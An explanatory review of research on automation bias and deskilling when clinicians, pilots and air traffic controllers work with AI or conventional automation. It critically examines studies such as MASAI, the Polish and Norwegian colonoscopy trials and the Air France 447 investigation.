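For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

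Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The same two figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for readers with moderate experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of its ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures show that radiologists can be badly misled, but they are a poor estimate of how often it happens at work, because the readings had no consequences for any patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. That does not hold for every system. The same review describes a sepsis warning model, deployed in hundreds of US hospitals, that missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and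 whose alerts were false about 88% of the time.

The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that right advice gave. Other experiments included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times. This result is more encouraging for experts than the mammography one, but it comes from very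 few readers.

A baseline also matters because doctors and AI systems often make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. The AI can therefore have caused at most the difference of about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. The study's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

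People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias seems to be the ordinary tendency to trust a confident adviser.

The most informative experiment on specialists working with a real AI is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a pathology study in which 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points with the AI and about 14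 without it.

For some genetic tests, though, the decision depends on whether the figure is above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assisted judgements, the experts crossed that line to agree with the AI. These moves corrected 29 errors and turned 38 right judgements into wrong ones. Although the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, it did slightly more harm than good among the moves that could have changed a decision.

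Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is based on all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate on wrong advice must be higher. But some reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study cannot show how many reversals would have happened anyway.

### Attention, effort, time and accountability

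A commission error usually starts when the AI's suggestion arrives before the person has formed a view. Instead of working out the answer, the person looks for signs that the suggestion is right. If checking is slow or the signs are ambiguous, the person stops early and accepts it. An omission error can happen without a suggestion, because an unmarked image or a silent alarm is enough to make the person think there is nothing to find.

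An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews observed the second process directly. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The group was small and the researchers had included many AI errors in the test set. But the result fits the older findings on pilots and controllers, and it shows that many readers missed cancers because they had barely looked at the evidence, not because they had weighed and dismissed it.

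When people suspect a mistake, the effort of correcting it affects whether they object. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than workers who only had to click, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The paper's abstract presents the missed errors as a harm, but overall accuracy was 68% for workers who had to type corrections and 66% for the others. Adjusting for differences between workers removed this gap.

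That distinction matters in safety-critical work because the two errors rarely do equal harm. A hospital that makes doctors justify each override of a drug warning in writing can expect fewer overrides, both mistaken and sensible. Whether this helps depends on how good the warnings are.

In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, with 19 in 280 judgements both with and without the countdown, but it made them more serious. The estimates in those cases were 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it.

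The reason may be that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as how far an expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% had a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Moving halfway can be a rational way to use good independent advice, but experts also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, though by less.

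The effect of accountability is harder to assess. An older study found less automation bias among people who knew they would have to answer for their performance or accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference, but a small prize is a weak substitute for having to explain a missed cancer. In medicine, accountability can also pressure doctors both to accept and to reject advice. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one.

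### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

Studies reviewed by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, mostly of conventional decision aids, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a nurse checks the doses an AI proposes. If one in ten is wrong, she finds a mistake on most shifts and has good reason to keep looking. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she can check carefully for months and find nothing, while the checking keeps patients waiting. She then checks less closely, which is reasonable on almost every occasion, but she also gets less practice at recognising errors.

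The remaining errors may also be inherently harder to catch. In the experiment on emissions tables, workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. The simple average across error types is about two-thirds. If developers fixed everything except the last kind, the same workers would catch fewer than a third of the remaining errors, even if they were just as careful. Developers can probably remove obvious errors more easily than plausible ones, so this pattern may be common, although nobody has tested it across successive versions of a medical AI.

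How fast trust builds is less clear. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI answers either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how workers treated the next seven. Three answers may be too few to change workers' trust, or the workers may have checked each table separately. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but had no comparison group that saw early errors, so their experiment cannot show whether the early correct suggestions caused the later deference.

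The better system may still cause fewer errors in total, even if people catch a smaller share of them. But a hospital cannot assume that its staff will catch a new version's errors as reliably as they caught the old one's.

### Rejecting good advice

A doctor who dismisses a correct warning can harm a patient as much as one who accepts a false reassurance. Dismissing a correct warning gets less attention, partly because the doctor is following their own judgement and so appears to be thinking independently. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans overall.

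A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews gives the clearest sign of wasted advice. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with ordinary reference sources and half with those sources plus GPT-4, a large language model (AI that generates text) that much stronger models have since replaced. Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

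In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both errors in one experiment. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

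In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages also include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

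That second conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 AI-advised trials, and the analysis contains 516. If it covers nearly all of them, the 44.4% includes cadets who rejected no advice because they were right from the start and the AI agreed with them. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, so similar totals could hide a difference in how the groups treated good advice.

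Other evidence does show the trade-off between the two errors. In the emissions experiment, people with a low opinion of AI caught more of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their scepticism improved accuracy because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. With an AI that was right 99 times in 100, the same scepticism would mostly lead people to reject correct answers. An employer who wants to choose or train sceptical reviewers needs to know the system's error rate first. The employer also has to track both errors, because measuring only how often staff agree with the AI doesn't show whether they agree when it is right.

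### Laboratory harm and the MASAI trial

AI support improved breast screening in the largest randomised trial, even though AI can easily mislead radiologists. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

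In the full trial population, readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less screen reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. If readers were making many omission errors, overlooking cancers because the AI had not marked them, more women should have returned with a cancer before their next screening.

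Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not prove a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it does not show that Swedish radiologists resist wrong advice. Radiologists may have missed some cancers through automation bias, because the AI left them unmarked, but found a larger number because the AI marked them. The trial measured only the net effect. The extra reader for high-risk scans may also have prevented some errors. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

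Results from other screening programmes point in the same direction, though less strongly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of trials, includes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. The review also includes a pooled effect for three trials, including these two, but with a warning not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

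Some of the gap between laboratory and clinic comes from the participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine with it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But the mammography and eye-tracking experiments found large effects even in professionals doing their own jobs. Their test sets contained many more AI errors than a good screening system makes, which probably explains more of the gap.

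The MASAI result therefore reflects an accurate AI, a narrow task and a programme that decided carefully who would read which mammograms. Checking the AI is also easy in mammography because a radiologist can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped more in image reading than in open-ended diagnosis, although no trial has tested the idea.

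### Explanations

Many designers hope that people will catch more errors if the AI explains itself. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

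| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (top choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

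*The ranges cover cases in which the explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong.*

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column offers little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, but that analysis excluded the cases where AI support mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the reasoning, so the question remains open.

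More strikingly, ranked lists were associated here with the most copying of wrong answers. Doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too soon, and a designer might well choose the format for safety. But a list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

Many medical AI systems offer a different kind of explanation, such as a coloured map of the areas that influenced a prediction. Sánchez notes that software computes these explanations after the prediction, that they do not reproduce the model's calculation, and that different methods can contradict each other on the same case. A persuasive map can increase trust without helping users tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

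### Confidence scores

Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, has proposed showing users the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. This should help if the probabilities are accurate, because readers could then concentrate on doubtful cases. But if the AI gives its errors probabilities as high as those it gives its correct answers, showing them only makes the errors more convincing. Liu and colleagues report that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right.

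The West Point experiment included a rough version of a confidence score. Some advice came with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and some with a note that testing was still in progress. Cadets switched nearly twice as often after the first note, while the public responded almost equally to both. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that cadets respond sensibly to signs of reliability. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets were relying on a note that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A badly calibrated confidence score would mislead them in the same way.

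People's own confidence is no better as a safeguard. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A hospital that asks staff whether they feel more confident with AI will probably hear that they do and learn little about whether the added confidence is justified.

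### Training

In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not make them immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

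The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice may not be due to training, although West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to. Selection, military discipline or a habit of sticking to decisions could explain the difference equally well. Older studies of conventional automation found different effects of training. In one, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and in another it reduced omission errors among student pilots.

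### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an AI's suggestion causes errors because people see it before forming their own view, the obvious remedy is to delay it. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainee doctors in which the trainees state their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. This also gives the supervisor a record of the trainee's initial thinking, so they can see if it later changes.

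The evidence for having people decide before they see the advice is limited. All participants in the West Point experiment gave an answer first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. They accepted wrong advice much less often than participants in the mammography experiment, but the people, the task and the advice were all different. A proper test would give the same professionals the same cases and vary only when the advice appears. It would also need to count how often they reject correct advice, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

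A stricter arrangement keeps the person's reading separate from the AI's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's separate assessment. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this found more cancers than conventional reading did. Because the radiologists never see the AI's marks, an unmarked image cannot make them less careful. This arrangement takes more staff time than the one in MASAI, because two people still read every scan, whereas MASAI cut the reading by 44% by using the AI to select scans that needed only one reader.

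## Taking over late and losing practised skill

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's advice works only if they can still judge it unaided. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes this ability in the people who may suddenly need it. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft with conventional automation.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it cannot handle a situation. Laboratory studies had shown that even motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour. Takeovers are rare and difficult because the machine already handles the easy cases.

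The operator is also badly prepared to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, since people recall quickly only what they use often. A person who has not been controlling the plant also does not know its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm does not get this preparation.

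She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training, so it may save less on staff than hoped. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors never acquire. A plant's good safety record in its early years may therefore be a poor guide to its later safety.

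### Where a takeover loses time

To take over, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Delays at each of these steps have caused accidents. In the Tempe crash, the operator of Uber's AI-driven car was slow to notice the problem because she was looking at her phone and the alert came too late to help.

Crews can also notice a fault but misunderstand its effects. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the crash of a Boeing 737 with conventional automation near Amsterdam in February 2009. The crew knew that the captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. They did not realise that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using the faulty readings and supplying too little thrust for the approach. The cockpit display showed the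 same message for two autothrottle behaviours, and the crew expected the harmless one. The aircraft stalled, and the crew could not recover it.

People take longer to decide when instructions conflict. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a conventional collision-avoidance device told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The procedures were ambiguous, and the crew followed the controller. According to Feary and Roth, studies ten years later found that crews might still follow a controller instead of the device, sometimes with good reason.

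The action itself usually takes the least time, but a wrong action takes longer because the person then has to undo it. Practice makes the action steadier, and it can also shorten both understanding and deciding, because a practised person may recognise a familiar pattern and apply a stored rule. A takeover test is therefore misleading if it stops timing when the person touches the controls. Such a test would count Uber's operator as having taken over 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

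### How much to automate

The difficulty of a takeover depends partly on how much the machine was doing beforehand. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
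| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

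These levels mainly describe who decides and who acts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a machine can also help earlier, and divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level for each stage. A hospital monitor, for example, might collect and analyse a patient's readings automatically but leave treatment entirely to the nurse. Both schemes are research tools. The European aviation regulator has separate levels for AI.

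Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey used the four stages to combine 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As automation did more of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, though less consistently. But people performed worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about what was going on. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. An AI that only points things out may still be unsafe, since the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that such an AI had not marked.

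The meta-analysis is also limited because it summarised the experiments by statistical significance, which indicates the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Most of the experiments were laboratory simulations whose participants had only just learned the task, so they could show people losing track of events but not losing long-practised skill. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. The operators' knowledge of the plant may have protected them. Designers should treat the trade-off as a risk rather than a certainty, and test for it in their own system with the people who will use it.

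### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with conventional automation crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives a detailed timeline of the pilots' failed attempt to take over from the automation.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The disagreement also switched off the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

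The pilot at the controls announced within about a second that he was flying. About ten seconds later, the crew remarked that they had lost the speed readings, but they did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Valid speed readings were back after about a minute. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling. The crew never understood that it had stalled, and it hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

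The aircraft's design made the stall harder to understand. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data that triggered it. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed rose and the warning started again. The BEA also found that the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, may have encouraged him to keep the nose up.

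The BEA found that the co-pilots in this crash had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there, so they may never have had the skill they needed. This explanation differs somewhat from the common view that the crash proves automation had made pilots forget how to fly. The investigators also found that startle played a large part. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and continued safely. The accident matches Bainbridge's description of people facing a sudden, unfamiliar emergency without practice or a clear picture of events, but a single crash cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost through automation. The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

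### The Polish colonoscopy study

To measure deskilling, researchers need to know how well people worked before the machine arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had that information for four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the live video. They were in a trial in which the AI was on for some dates and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

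The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

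Other conditions also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but the study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends on inspection while drawing the camera out. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

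The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the same three months, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided performance had worsened, and that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefit. A simpler possible explanation is that the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time to find them. After adjustment, the difference between AI-assisted examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not statistically significant, so it does not establish which explanation is right.

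The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, although they did about a quarter of the examinations. The clinics with the highest initial rates also fell furthest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the clinics.

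The loss of skill could be real even though two other measures did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats a critic's common objection that these results are hard to reconcile with such a loss. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth that was similar in proportion to the main result and narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed about the same, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but these are usually larger, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss the small ones first.

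Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how an adenoma looks. They may instead have paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise the automated part of a task less and put their effort elsewhere. The remedy depends on the cause, since a doctor whose attention has slipped may need only a reminder, but one who has lost the skill needs retraining. Three of the researchers replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

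### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Across the three phases, this was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced doctors. In the less experienced group, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

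For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian data therefore make a fall that large unlikely among these doctors, although the two measures differed and a smaller fall is still possible. The AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The result for the less experienced group is less certain because some did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

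Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be temporary. If so, doctors could recover their skill after a clinic gives up its AI, but they might still perform worse just after an unexpected failure. Such a poor start might not show in the Norwegian rates, which are averages over many examinations, during which the doctors could have regained their habits.

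A larger Japanese study does not fit that explanation well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline, even though doctors were using AI in the other rooms at the time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant change.

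Ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some loss of skill in this study, which had no group of doctors who never used AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included people who developed the system. The editorial also wrongly reports that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. Together, the three studies make rapid, general deskilling in colonoscopy look unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller loss, or a larger one among doctors who rely heavily on the AI.

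### Air traffic controllers

Controllers have less time than doctors to recover from a failure, because the aircraft keep moving. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law. In an August 2026 article on allAfrica, she reports complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills. Controllers also said that their workload rose when automation failed, and Hendrikse warns that at that point they may lack the experience for procedural control, which means keeping aircraft apart with position reports and timing instead of radar.

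The survey also found causes outside the individual controller. Training did not fully prepare controllers for the automated systems, and some procedures were written for older equipment. Most respondents said their systems did not work together and they used unofficial workarounds, which led to incidents such as aircraft coming too close to each other. Respondents said they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none knew how their own operations already used it.

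Hendrikse's article does not give the number of respondents or separate AI from conventional automation, and a survey can record only what controllers believe about their skills. She began studying the question after South African general aviation accidents rose by 69% and incidents by 77% in 2021–22. These increases are weak evidence against automation because the comparison year was during the pandemic, when people flew less.

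Engineers are testing systems that would have controllers handle more traffic. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built an AI-supported "digital controller" that performs some tasks independently and agrees with the human controller on who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that in simulations, such teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector (the block of airspace that a controller or team manages). The article does not mention any test in which the digital controller failed.

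A test of what happens when the software stops would matter more than the 25% figure. Suppose a sector's limit is 40 aircraft and the team is handling 50 when the software stops. The human controller is then 10 aircraft over the limit and may have only a vague idea of what the software was doing with some of the aircraft. A safe design would need a way to reduce the traffic quickly, or a traffic limit low enough for the human controller to manage alone. The researchers could test this by switching off the digital controller without warning at the busiest moment and recording how long the human controller takes to understand the situation and how close the aircraft come to one another.

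### Does practice without AI preserve skill?

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand briefly on every shift or, failing that, practise in a simulator. She cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not imagined. Doctors now make similar proposals. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off and to record performance separately with and without it. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose regular "AI-off" tests for trainee surgeons, in which the trainee reaches a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the AI's. They take the idea from US aviation guidance for airlines on maintaining pilots' manual flying skills.

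These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown that they work for AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) that there is no established solution to deskilling.

Aviation has some indirect evidence, all from conventional automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach in a simulator less precisely than short-haul pilots. The difference in recent practice is the likely reason, though the pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were largely intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking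 that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds for AI, practising only manual control will miss the skills most at risk.

The colonoscopy studies include an unplanned test of whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. In the months after the Polish clinics introduced the system, the doctors did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. Few hospitals would schedule that much AI-off time, yet unaided detection still fell. If the fall was real and the AI caused it, regularly switching the AI off was not enough to prevent it. If other changes caused the fall, the study is not evidence that the doctors needed extra practice. The Japanese doctors also alternated and did not get worse, but the study had no comparison group that always used AI, so it is unclear whether alternating protected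 them.

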